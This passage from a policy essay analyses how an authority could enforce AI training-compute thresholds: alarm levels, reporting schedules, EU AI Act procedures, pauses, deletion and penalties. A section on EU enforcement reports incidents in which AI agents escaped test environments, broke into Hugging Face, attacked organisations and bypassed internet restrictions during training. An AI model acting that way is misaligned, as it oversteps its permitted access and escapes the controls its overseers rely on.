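| 40% utilisation, accurate reports | 7.6 × 10^25 | 49 | 56 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| 60% utilisation, accurate reports | 6.4 × 10^25 | 42 | 49 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| 40% utilisation, 30% margin | 5.8 × 10^25 | 35 | 42 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
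| 60% utilisation, 30% margin | 4.9 × 10^25 | 35 | 42 | 7.2 × 10^25 |

The last two rows give the same date because each weekly report adds about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes the total past both levels at once. In all four rows, the model stays below the ceiling. But if the authority ended the run on day 42, an honest developer would lose 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP of its allowance, or more than 16 days of training. Asking for better records at that point would burden the developer much less.

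An authority can't calculate an alarm level without knowing how long its response will take, but decision time is easy to overlook. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, stops at the detection of a violation and doesn't specify the response. If the developer had 30 days to answer questions before the authority decided, the total delay under weekly reporting would rise from 14 to 39 days. The alarm level would fall to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation and to zero at 60%.

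### A fixed alarm level in shark fishing

The US National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) has long used an alarm level for Atlantic sharks. Under its older rule, it closed a fishery once landings had reached, or were about to reach, 80% of the quota. NMFS said the other 20% was meant to cover slow data entry from paper forms, late reports from fish dealers, landings during the five days' notice before a closure, and fishing that continued in state waters afterwards.

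According to NMFS's *Atlantic Highly Migratory Species; Commercial Porbeagle Shark Fishery Closure* (2011), dealers had to report fish received in the first half of a month by the 25th, and fish received in the second half by the 10th of the next month. The data could therefore be about 25 days old, and with the notice period, the margin had to cover a total delay of about 30 days.

Dealers later switched to electronic reports, which are due each week by the Tuesday after the reporting week ends. In February 2018, NMFS proposed leaving a fishery open at 80% of its quota if it didn't expect landings to reach 100% before the season ended. By 2021, that condition was in force and the minimum notice before a closure had fallen to four days (NMFS, 2021). NOAA Fisheries' *2026 Atlantic Shark Commercial Fishery Landings and Retention Limit Updates* (2026) describes the same rule, which NMFS applies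 to preliminary landings estimates.

A fixed percentage would work less well for compute because clusters differ so much in speed. The fictional developer would use the last 20% of a 10^26 FLOP ceiling in less than 12 days at 40% utilisation and less than 8 days at 60%, both shorter than the weekly schedule's 14-day delay. A developer with 5,000 chips would take 117 days at 40% utilisation, so the authority would intervene months too early.

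The exception for fisheries that won't reach their quota is harder to copy because the developer chooses when a training run ends, whereas a fishing season has a fixed end. If the developer says it will stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the authority could let the run continue past the alarm level, but would be relying on a promise. The authority would have better grounds for allowing this if the compute provider had agreed to switch off the chips at 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

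### Faster reports or more accurate ones

An authority that wants to intervene later without risking a breach can demand faster or more accurate reports. The table compares improvements to the weekly schedule while keeping the 5 days allowed for a decision. The error is how much the true total may exceed the reported one.

| Reports | Trigger at 40% utilisation (10^25 FLOP) | Trigger at 60% utilisation (10^25 FLOP) |
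|---|---|---|
| Weekly, 30% error | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Weekly, 15% error | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Daily and due the next day, 30% error | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Weekly, no error | 7.6 | 6.4 |

Switching to daily reports raises the trigger more than halving the reporting error does. Eliminating the error would raise it more than daily reports do, though only slightly at 60% utilisation, but no developer can report without error. At 40% utilisation, daily reports raise the trigger as much as cutting the error from 30% to about 12% would. At 60%, the error would have to fall below 2% to have the same effect as daily reports.

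Long delays can outweigh the benefit of exact reports. If exact reports have a total delay of L days and u is the highest plausible daily use, the trigger is 10^26 − uL. Daily reports with a 30% error and a total delay of 7 days give a trigger of (10^26 − 7u) / 1.3. The two triggers are equal when L is about 19 days at 40% utilisation, or just over 14 days at 60%. If exact reports take longer than that, the daily reports allow a higher trigger despite their error. Monthly reports due after 30 days would leave the authority without a usable trigger even if they were exact.

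For the developer with 5,000 chips, the break-even point at 40% utilisation is about 140 days, so accuracy matters more than speed on almost any schedule. As a rough guide, an authority should prioritise faster reports while the computation that could go unseen exceeds about a third of the threshold. Below that level, its time is probably better spent on utilisation logs and independent checks.

### Notice before training starts

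A rule can also require developers to give notice before they train. The EU's AI Act gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The notification's usefulness depends on the second condition. Without it, the fictional developer could wait until its model crossed the threshold on day 6 and then notify on day 20, when its training compute would total 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

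The European Commission expects providers to act much sooner. Because they plan a run and allocate chips in advance, they should estimate the model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate meets the threshold, the two-week period starts. If it doesn't, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life, and notify the Commission if the model later meets the threshold or is going to meet it.

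The notification must state the amount of computation to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. A provider gains little legally by filing late, because its duties begin when the model meets the condition for classification, whether or not it has notified the Commission. The Commission may also fine it for failing to notify.

The Act doesn't define when a provider "knows" that its model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues identified six points at which a developer could notify, but warned that the usual timing varies considerably between companies.

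| Point | Usual timing | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Most time to prepare | Very uncertain total |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Basic specifications available | Total still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Estimates based on test runs | Method may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | High confidence, little compute spent | Little time for the authority |
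| Start of training | Day 0 | Direct measurement possible | Too late for easy prevention |
| End of training | Typically after 2 to 6 months | Exact total | Too late for prevention |

They prefer that the developer first notify the authority when it commits resources, after it has settled the configuration and reserved the chips but before it starts the main run. The developer can then report the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and number format, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the assumptions behind its estimate. Because there is no model to test yet, they recommend further notifications when training ends and when the model is final.

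The study is inconsistent about how long before training developers commit their chips. The table gives a few days to two weeks, but the summary gives one to three weeks in one place and typically three to four weeks in another. The difference matters because notification is due within two weeks of the commitment. A developer that committed its chips four weeks ahead would have to notify at least two weeks before training. One that committed them three days ahead could wait until day 11 of training, when the fictional developer's model would have used 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could solve this by also requiring notification before training starts.

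Advance notice works less well for continuous training, where a developer may never make one large commitment. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer give notice when it commits to a training programme it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. Advance notice is also difficult for large later stages of training, because the developer already has an architecture and can begin quickly.

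A plan can't replace later reports either. If the fictional developer planned to run its chips for 50 to 70 days at 40% utilisation, the total would be between 8.5 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The authority would know that a breach was possible but not whether one would happen. But the plan would give the authority the number of chips, which it needs to calculate an alarm level.

### Reporting every quarter

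The US Commerce Department proposed combining advance notice with regular reports in 2024, under an executive order that President Trump later revoked. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to notify the department of training runs above 10^26 operations and of very large computing clusters every quarter, by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each notification would have covered the quarter just ended and activities planned for the following six months.

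The department would then have sent questions about matters such as security and safety tests:

- 30 days to answer the first questions
- 14 days to correct an incomplete notification or answer
- 7 days to answer requests for clarification

The department proposed quarterly reporting to balance timely information against a predictable, manageable burden. After reporting a covered activity, a company with nothing new to declare would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. The department expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies at the time and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. AGORA's 2024 entry lists the proposal as neither enacted nor finalised.

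The six-month outlook could have given the government ample warning of most large runs, since developers usually plan their infrastructure at least three months ahead, but it could have missed a run that was decided on late. If the fictional developer had decided on April 16 to start training immediately, it would not have had to notify the department until July 15, 90 days later, when the model would have used 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer would then have had another 30 days to answer questions, so the total could have reached 2.05 × 10^26 FLOP before the department learned any details.

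The schedule would have been even slower for measuring past use. On July 14, the latest notification would have covered activities up to March 31, so the data would have been 105 days old, which corresponds to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP for the fictional developer. This schedule was defensible for a trigger threshold intended to inform the government. For a training ceiling, the department would also have needed a rule requiring companies to notify it before starting any covered run.

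Quarterly deadlines have reappeared in New York, where state guidance sets them for large developers' summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, according to Legal 500's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These summaries cover risks, so they don't make up for the lack of regular compute reports.

### Continuous measurement

The next table compares periodic schedules with continuous measurement in the running example. It assumes accurate totals, 5 days to make a decision and a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP.

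| Schedule | Longest data age | Unseen FLOP at 40% | Alarm level at 40% | Alarm level at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, due after 15 days | 105 days | 1.8 × 10^26 | None | None |
| Monthly, due after 30 days | 60 days | 1.03 × 10^26 | None | None |
| Monthly, due after 2 days | 32 days | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| Weekly, due after 2 days | 9 days | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
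| Daily, due the next day | 2 days | 3.4 × 10^24 | 8.8 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^25 |
| Continuous | 0 days | 0 | 9.1 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 |

Moving from monthly to weekly reports brings most of the benefit. Replacing daily reports with continuous measurement adds little because the authority still needs 5 days to decide. Keeping daily reports and shortening the decision to 2 days would help more.

Continuous measurement can be worse than periodic reporting if the instrument is inaccurate. An electricity meter can send readings every minute, but under the earlier assumptions the actual computation could be 1.9 times the central estimate based on those readings. At 40% utilisation, the authority would have to intervene once the estimated total reached about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. With weekly reports that have a 30% error, it could wait until the estimate reached 5.8 × 10^25. The meter is still useful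 between reports for checking whether the cluster has suddenly become busier.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that a possible agreement between the United States and China should include measurement during training. His example would require both countries to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and to allow monitoring of it. If monitors discover a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, he writes, the system provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants evidence from the chips during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that escalate in stages.

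Frequent measurement also reveals more about the developer. Daley points out that even a series of aggregate figures may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, while chip outages may show how reliable a country's computing capacity is. The other side could combine such figures with satellite images, hiring and publications, and analyse them again years later with better tools. He fears a cycle in which each side restricts access to protect its secrets, which increases doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

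This objection is strongest between rival governments, but a domestic authority should consider it too. It could ask for daily totals and let the developer keep detailed logs on its own premises until an alarm justified inspecting them. Daily totals would still reveal how training varied from day to day, so the authority might begin with weekly reports and move to daily ones only as a model approached its alarm level. The fictional developer could report weekly for the first month and daily after that.

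### False alarms and missed breaches

Any alarm level based on uncertain figures will sometimes lead the authority to intervene against a developer that would have stayed below the threshold. Raising the alarm level makes this less frequent, but the authority also misses more real breaches. Suppose an authority estimates each model's final total with a standard error of 10^25 FLOP and inspects every developer whose estimate exceeds the alarm level. In one year, 20 lawful models finish at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and one developer exceeds the 10^26 FLOP threshold, with a total of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP.

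| Cutoff (FLOP) | Expected false alarms among 20 lawful models | Chance of missing the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10^25 | 6.9 | 2% |
| 9.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 | 7% |
| 9.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 | 16% |
| 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.5 | 31% |

If the authority used the ceiling itself as its cutoff, it would raise few false alarms against lawful developers but miss nearly a third of breaches of this size. More accurate estimates would reduce both kinds of error. If the standard error were halved, the authority could set the cutoff at 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP and expect one false alarm every two years, while missing only 0.1% of such breaches.

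A false alarm mainly harms the developer and its customers. If the authority halted the fictional developer's run, the idle cluster would cost $2.4 million a day at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that shutting off AI chips entirely could disrupt critical services or stop work that produces a great deal of economic value. It favours methods that would stop prohibited training and let permitted work continue. A missed breach mainly harms the public, who face whatever risk the ceiling was meant to prevent, and competitors that obeyed it.

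If F is the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a missed breach and p the probability that the developer will break the limit, intervening makes sense when

p > F / (F + M)

An authority that considers a missed breach nine times as harmful as a false alarm should act once the probability of a breach exceeds 10%. If it considers them equally harmful, it should wait until the probability exceeds 50%. Engineers can help estimate this probability, and accountants can estimate the cost of idle chips. But estimates of the harm from a missed breach depend on how dangerous people think an unapproved model would be, and they disagree widely about that.

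F is usually smaller under a trigger threshold, so a lower alarm level is easier to justify. But F can still be considerable under the EU's rules. A provider that disputes its model's classification must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission designated the model on its own judgement, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment.

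### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes. *On-site inspection for verification of a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* explains that seismic monitoring leaves a small number of events unidentified, and that inspections were intended to resolve the suspicious ones.

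In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not the results of a technical calculation. Each side also had to consider that inspectors might spy. The negotiators also disagreed about how inspections should work, among other things. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

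In the compute example, if every alarm leads to an inspection, an authority limited to about three inspections of lawful developers a year would need a cutoff near 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP and would miss 7% of breaches. If it could make seven, it could lower the cutoff to 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP and miss 2%. Whether catching those extra breaches is worth intruding on lawful developers four more times a year can't be decided by statistics alone. *Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban* likewise leaves the acceptable level of risk to each nation's political and military judgement.

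A later treaty shows how measurement error can lead to accusations of a violation. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. By the late 1980s, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, and the Reagan administration had reported likely violations to Congress. But when analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about the same number appeared to exceed 150 kilotons. Statistical studies concluded that the Soviet results were consistent with compliance. If a country tests exactly at the limit, random error will put about half of the measurements above it.

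Opponents of an agreement can also exploit real uncertainty. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real but difficult to carry out, and the two camps made different assumptions about how well it would work in practice. Daley expects similar arguments over how large an undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect under a compute threshold, with what probability, and how quickly.

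He recommends that the parties test their methods together, state the remaining uncertainty openly, and agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach. For a domestic authority, this would mean publishing the alarm-level formula, the assumed utilisation and the expected rate of false alarms before any run begins. A developer could then see when it would attract attention and leave enough margin. However, a developer that wanted to cheat would also know exactly how much it could under-report without setting off an alarm. The authority can reduce that risk by keeping the timing of its spot checks secret.

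## Acting on a provisional figure

An alarm level determines when the authority should intervene, but not what actions the authority may take. When the level is reached, the authority usually has only a provisional figure, which may include default values for missing days and corrections for late reports. It should therefore start with steps that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, and require stronger evidence for steps with more serious consequences.

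### How much proof each step needs

The standard of proof is how sure the authority must be before it acts. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. No compute law yet has a complete scale of this kind, but the following one would suit the two kinds of threshold:

| Step | Trigger threshold | Training ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Request records | The plausible range reaches the threshold; the developer must answer | The total reaches the alarm level; the developer must answer within days |
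| Provisional finding | A crossing is more likely than not; the authority explains its estimate | A breach is plausible before the next report; the authority explains its estimate |
| Hearing | Before the finding takes effect; the developer must show what is wrong with it | Same burden, but a short pause may come first |
| Interim measures | Prima facie breach of a duty and urgent danger; the authority must prove both | Prima facie case that the run will pass the ceiling; the authority must prove it again at each renewal |
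| Reconciliation | More likely than not, on the final records, which the developer supplies | Same |
| Correction | More likely than not; the authority must prove it | Same, but near certainty before deleting a model |
| Penalty | Clear proof of a breach and of fault; the authority must prove both | Same |

A prima facie case is evidence that would establish the breach if the developer did not rebut it. Under a trigger threshold, the authority can hear the developer first, because the developer can still perform its duties late. Under a ceiling, a hearing may take longer than the rest of the run, so the authority has to pause training before it hears the developer. The pause should lapse within days unless better evidence supports it.

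Suppose the authority's estimate of a model's total has a standard error of 10^25 FLOP, and it has no other reason to think the true total is high or low:

| Estimated total (FLOP) | Chance that the true total exceeds 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 9.0 × 10^25 | 16% |
| 9.5 × 10^25 | 31% |
| 1.0 × 10^26 | 50% |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 84% |
| 1.16 × 10^26 | 95% |

Lawyers rarely put numbers on standards of proof, apart from "more likely than not", which means above 50%. If a penalty required a 95% probability, the authority could punish the fictional developer only if its estimate exceeded the ceiling by more than nine days of training. If final records halved the standard error, the estimate needed would fall to 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, which is a good reason to leave penalties until last.

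The earlier rule for intervening, p > F / (F + M), shows why a pause needs less proof than deletion. At $2 per chip-hour, a mistaken one-week pause costs the fictional developer about $17 million. Deleting a lawful model after 58 days of training costs it about $139 million. If the authority values the harm from a missed breach at $150 million, the required probabilities are:

- for the pause: 17 / (17 + 150) ≈ 10%
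- for deletion: 139 / (139 + 150) ≈ 48%

The standard for deleting a model should be much higher than 48%, because deletion is irreversible and the calculation leaves out the model's value to its owner and customers.

A conservative estimate can't replace the estimates in the table, because it is deliberately high. In the example of eight missing days, the 60% default gave a total of 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, while the average of the recorded days gave only 9.6 × 10^25. The higher figure can justify a pause under a ceiling. Suppose the compute provider's records then show that the chips were switched off for three of the eight days. The default would then apply to only five days, and the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^25. The authority would lift the pause and let the developer train for another three days. A fine based on the first figure would have punished the developer because the authority had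 chosen a cautious estimate.

### From a request to a designation in the EU

The EU procedure is designed for a trigger threshold, but it covers most of these steps. It usually begins informally. The European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its first tool of choice and says it may use formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

A regulator can formally request information without proof that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider must supply the information and is responsible for errors even if its lawyers send the reply. A request about compute would work best if it named specific records, such as weekly chip-hours and the utilisation logs for the same weeks.

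If a provider never notified the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. The power appears in the European Commission's *Article 52*, and the Commission's guidelines explain two versions of it with very different consequences for a late discovery:

- The model met the condition for high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, and the provider failed to notify. Under paragraph 46 of the guidelines, the duties run from the moment the model met that condition.
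- The Commission judges that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The duties then run only from the moment the provider learns of the decision.

Suppose the fictional developer intends to sell its model in the EU, passes 10^25 FLOP on day 6 and doesn't tell the Commission, which finds out on day 200. Under the first version, the developer has already owed the duties for 194 days, while under the second it owes them only from day 200. The Commission may prefer the second version when the records are poor, because it doesn't depend on an exact FLOP count, but the duties would then not be backdated.

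### Contesting the figure

A provider arguing that its model poses no systemic risk must supply the evidence (paragraph 34 of the guidelines), and its arguments must manifestly call into question the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities (paragraph 37). Before rejecting the arguments, the European Commission sends the provider a draft decision and lets it respond and see the case file (paragraph 36). Planned or existing safeguards aren't grounds for an exemption, because the Commission treats them as a way to meet the provider's duties.

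The provider's duties continue during the dispute (paragraph 41). If the provider loses, it has owed them since the model met the condition. If it wins, they end only on the day it learns of the decision (paragraph 42). This rule is tolerable when the duties are to evaluate and secure a model, because that work has some value even if the model turns out to be harmless. Under a ceiling on training compute, the same rule would keep a run idle throughout the dispute even if the run turned out to be lawful.

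These paragraphs deal with a model's capabilities and risks, and cover disputes over the compute count in much less detail. If a developer says it used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the Commission thinks it used 1.1 × 10^25, the presumption hasn't clearly arisen, so the Commission would probably have to prove that the developer crossed the threshold. The developer must still hand over its records, and a false answer is itself punishable. This division is fair, since the developer holds the logs and the Commission wants to impose the duties.

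### Findings, interim measures and fines

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure for fines. It entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission first sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and the Commission may disregard anything that arrives after the deadline. The fictional developer's cluster performs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 21 days.

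In urgent cases, the regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before it opens proceedings. The Commission needs a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the AI Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It may, for example, stop a provider from releasing a model, but the regulation doesn't mention stopping a training run. Passing 10^25 FLOP isn't itself an infringement, so a developer that notified on time and met its other duties could keep training, however much compute it had used.

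Another safeguard, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure is taken. If the matter is too urgent for that, they get a prompt hearing afterwards. Regulators enforcing a compute ceiling could use the urgent procedure for pauses.

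Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €50 million can be fined up to 30% of it. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

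The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The difference between correcting an error and penalising it matters most when the error is honest. If a developer carefully estimated 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25, the duties still apply from the day training actually crossed the threshold, but the developer may not be fined. A developer that ignored a second building full of chips was at least negligent.

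The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from when it ends. A request for information or the opening of proceedings restarts this period, which normally cannot exceed ten years in total. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete or misleading information. These periods leave ample time to reconcile a provisional figure with final data, provided the data still exist. Developers and compute providers should therefore have to keep raw usage logs for at least five years, and longer once a case has begun.

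### EU enforcement so far

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, so the Commission can't yet penalise them for breaches involving those models.

The first formal requests for information followed the same month. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. In one set, the Commission asked leading developers about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The title could mislead a provider, because Mondaq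 explains that answering a simple request about certain AI systems is voluntary, whereas Article 91 obliges the provider of a general-purpose model to reply.

A second round concerned incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from test environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. In Lisbon in November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall picture. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

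The Commission received the replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not fined OpenAI or Anthropic.

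None of these reported cases is about a compute total, so the Commission's method for disputed FLOP counts remains untested. But they do indicate how quickly the Commission acts. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, and the Commission was still reading replies four months later. In four months, the fictional developer's cluster performs about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice what a ceiling of 10^26 would allow. An authority enforcing a ceiling would therefore need a separate emergency procedure that takes days.

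### Pausing a run

A pause is the mildest remedy that stops total training compute from growing. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters and the other data needed to resume training, so an orderly halt loses little finished work. The main drawback is that chips sit idle. The authority can let the developer use them to serve customers, but it then has to make sure that the developer doesn't continue training while claiming to do so.

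OpenAI showed in 2026 that a leading developer can halt large-scale training. According to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), after the Hugging Face incident it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning intended for deployment, and it held back its largest planned run until August 28. In September it announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent in a training run had bypassed internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It made resuming conditional on further safeguards.

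Both pauses were voluntary and had nothing to do with compute thresholds. OpenAI decided when to stop and, in August, when to restart. The pauses are evidence that a training run can be halted without destroying it, but not that an authority could force an unwilling developer to stop or check from outside that it had. If the chips are rented, an order to the compute provider would be more reliable than one to the developer.

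### Restricting or deleting a model

If the developer has already passed the ceiling, a pause cannot prevent the breach, and the authority has to deal with the model itself. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act says the European Commission may ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers suitable commitments to reduce such a risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

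Restricting sales doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally, for example to write software or generate training data. A recall achieves little once the developer has published the weights (the model's parameters), because anyone may have copied them. For an unpublished model, the authority could instead order the developer to keep the weights encrypted until the final records arrive. An independent custodian might hold part of the decryption key, so the developer couldn't decrypt them alone. This protects the public almost as well as deletion if no other copy exists, and the authority can reverse it if the provisional figure was wrong.

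Deletion doesn't have to cover the whole model. If the fictional developer stopped at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, it could go back to a checkpoint from below the ceiling and delete every later version. It would lose about six days of training instead of 64. But the authority needs to know the total at that checkpoint. If reports may understate use by 30%, the latest safe checkpoint is the one with a reported total of

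10^26 / 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Better records would therefore let the developer keep up to 13 more days of work. The order would also have to cover synthetic data from the deleted versions and any smaller models trained to imitate them. Otherwise, the developer could transfer much of what the extra training achieved to another model, and the EU's counting rule for distillation would not count the deleted model's training toward the other model's total.

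### Why repayment works for fish and not for models

The authority could also deduct the overrun from the developer's next allowance. This works for fishing quotas because fisheries managers care mainly about the total catch over several seasons.

A ceiling on each model is instead meant to prevent anyone from building a model above a certain size, so it applies to the largest total for any one model rather than the sum across models. Suppose the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer trains one model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and, after a deduction, another with 8 × 10^25. The average is exactly 10^26, but the first model is still 20% over the ceiling.

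Deducting excess compute from a later allowance would make sense if the limit were an annual allowance for a company or country, intended to slow AI development overall. Even then, the delay would matter, because a developer can use an early lead to attract customers or speed up its research. If the limit applies to individual models, a smaller later allowance is best understood as a penalty.

### When missing records count against the developer

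All these remedies require evidence, and the developer controls most of it. An adverse inference is an assumption that missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it. The case for it is that if the authority must prove a breach from the developer's logs, a guilty developer does better by losing them than by handing them over. Tiered default values remove part of this advantage, but they only fill in a number for known chips. An adverse inference can also help decide whether the developer ran undeclared chips or mislabelled its work.

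The EU already has a few small rules of this type. If a company doesn't explain which parts of a document are confidential, the European Commission may assume that none are. It may also treat an unreadable file as never received, but it must tell the sender and allow time for a replacement. The maximum fine is the same for ignoring a request for information as for breaking the Act's main rules, so a company that doesn't respond won't necessarily pay less.

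Innocent failures are the most obvious objection. Suppose 20 lawful developers and one violator are training large models. Each lawful developer has a 10% chance of losing important records, and the violator has an 80% chance of "losing" them. The authority should expect two innocent losses and 0.8 guilty ones, so the chance that a developer with missing records is the violator is

0.8 / (0.8 + 2) ≈ 29%

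Before the records were lost, the probability of a violation was about 5%. Missing records are thus strong enough evidence to justify an inspection and perhaps a short pause, but far too weak for a fine. If mandatory backups cut innocent losses to 1%, the probability of a violation after a loss would rise to 80%. The authority can draw a stronger inference from missing records when it has first made records easy to keep, for example by requiring a second copy at the compute provider.

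Small companies may have less reliable records and fewer lawyers. This objection has limited force for an original model above 10^25 FLOP, since renting enough H100s to train one costs about $14 million at 40% utilisation. The objection is stronger for companies that modify someone else's model, because the default cutoffs for modifications are much lower. A fine of up to €15 million could ruin these companies, so the requirement of proportionality is very important for them.

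A developer may also withhold records to protect trade secrets rather than to hide computation. The EU regulation's rules on access to a case file offer a model. They generally let outside lawyers and technical experts read unredacted documents under strict terms, without passing them to the company that hired them. A compute authority could likewise send an independent expert to read logs on the developer's premises and report only the total. A developer that refused this arrangement could much less plausibly claim to be protecting trade secrets.

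Due process requires that the developer know which records it must keep and what will happen if it doesn't. An authority shouldn't draw an inference from a missing record if no rule required that record or the authority never clearly requested it. The developer should be able to ask for more time, which the EU regulation allows if the developer gives reasons before the deadline. It should also be able to rebut the inference with other evidence, such as repair tickets or provider bills. The inference can shift the burden of producing evidence to the developer, but the authority should still have to prove the breach before it imposes a penalty.

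### Separate penalties for late and missing reports

Many of these objections lose force if the authority doesn't treat every failure alike. A graded scale might look like this:

| What happened | Figure the authority uses | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A complete report arrived late | A default value, then the reported figure | Daily charge |
| The developer lost records and disclosed it at once | Provider records, or a default value | None the first time |
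| The developer lost records and said nothing | A high default value | Fixed fine, higher for repeated failures |
| The developer ignored a specific request | Peak speed for the missing period | Up to the fine for the suspected breach |
| The developer falsified or destroyed records | The highest total that other evidence allows | The heaviest fine |

A separate charge for lateness lets the authority respond to a missed deadline without first deciding whether the developer crossed the threshold. The charge has to be large enough for the developer to notice. New York's $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement is about 0.04% of the daily rental cost of the fictional developer's cluster. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a US Senate bill from September 2026 would allow up to $250,000 per violation per day. That is about 10% of the rental cost.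 Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them.

A charge tied to the amount of hardware would treat companies of different sizes more evenly. At 5% of the rental value of the chips whose use is unreported, the fictional developer would pay $120,000 a day and a developer with 5,000 chips would pay $12,000. Under a ceiling, a daily charge is not enough by itself, because a rich developer could treat it as a fee for training in secret. The authority would also have to stop the provider from supplying more chip-hours once a report was more than a few days late.

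The authority should treat prompt disclosure leniently because it may have no other way to learn of an error. If a developer finds that its logs omitted a cluster and reports this within two weeks, before anyone asks, the authority could correct the total without a fine. But the developer's duties must still run from the date it actually crossed the threshold, and it must still return any model above a ceiling to a lawful checkpoint. Otherwise, a developer could understate its use until the run ended, then claim to have just found the mistake and keep the model. A developer that reports the same kind of error in every run should lose this exemption from fines.
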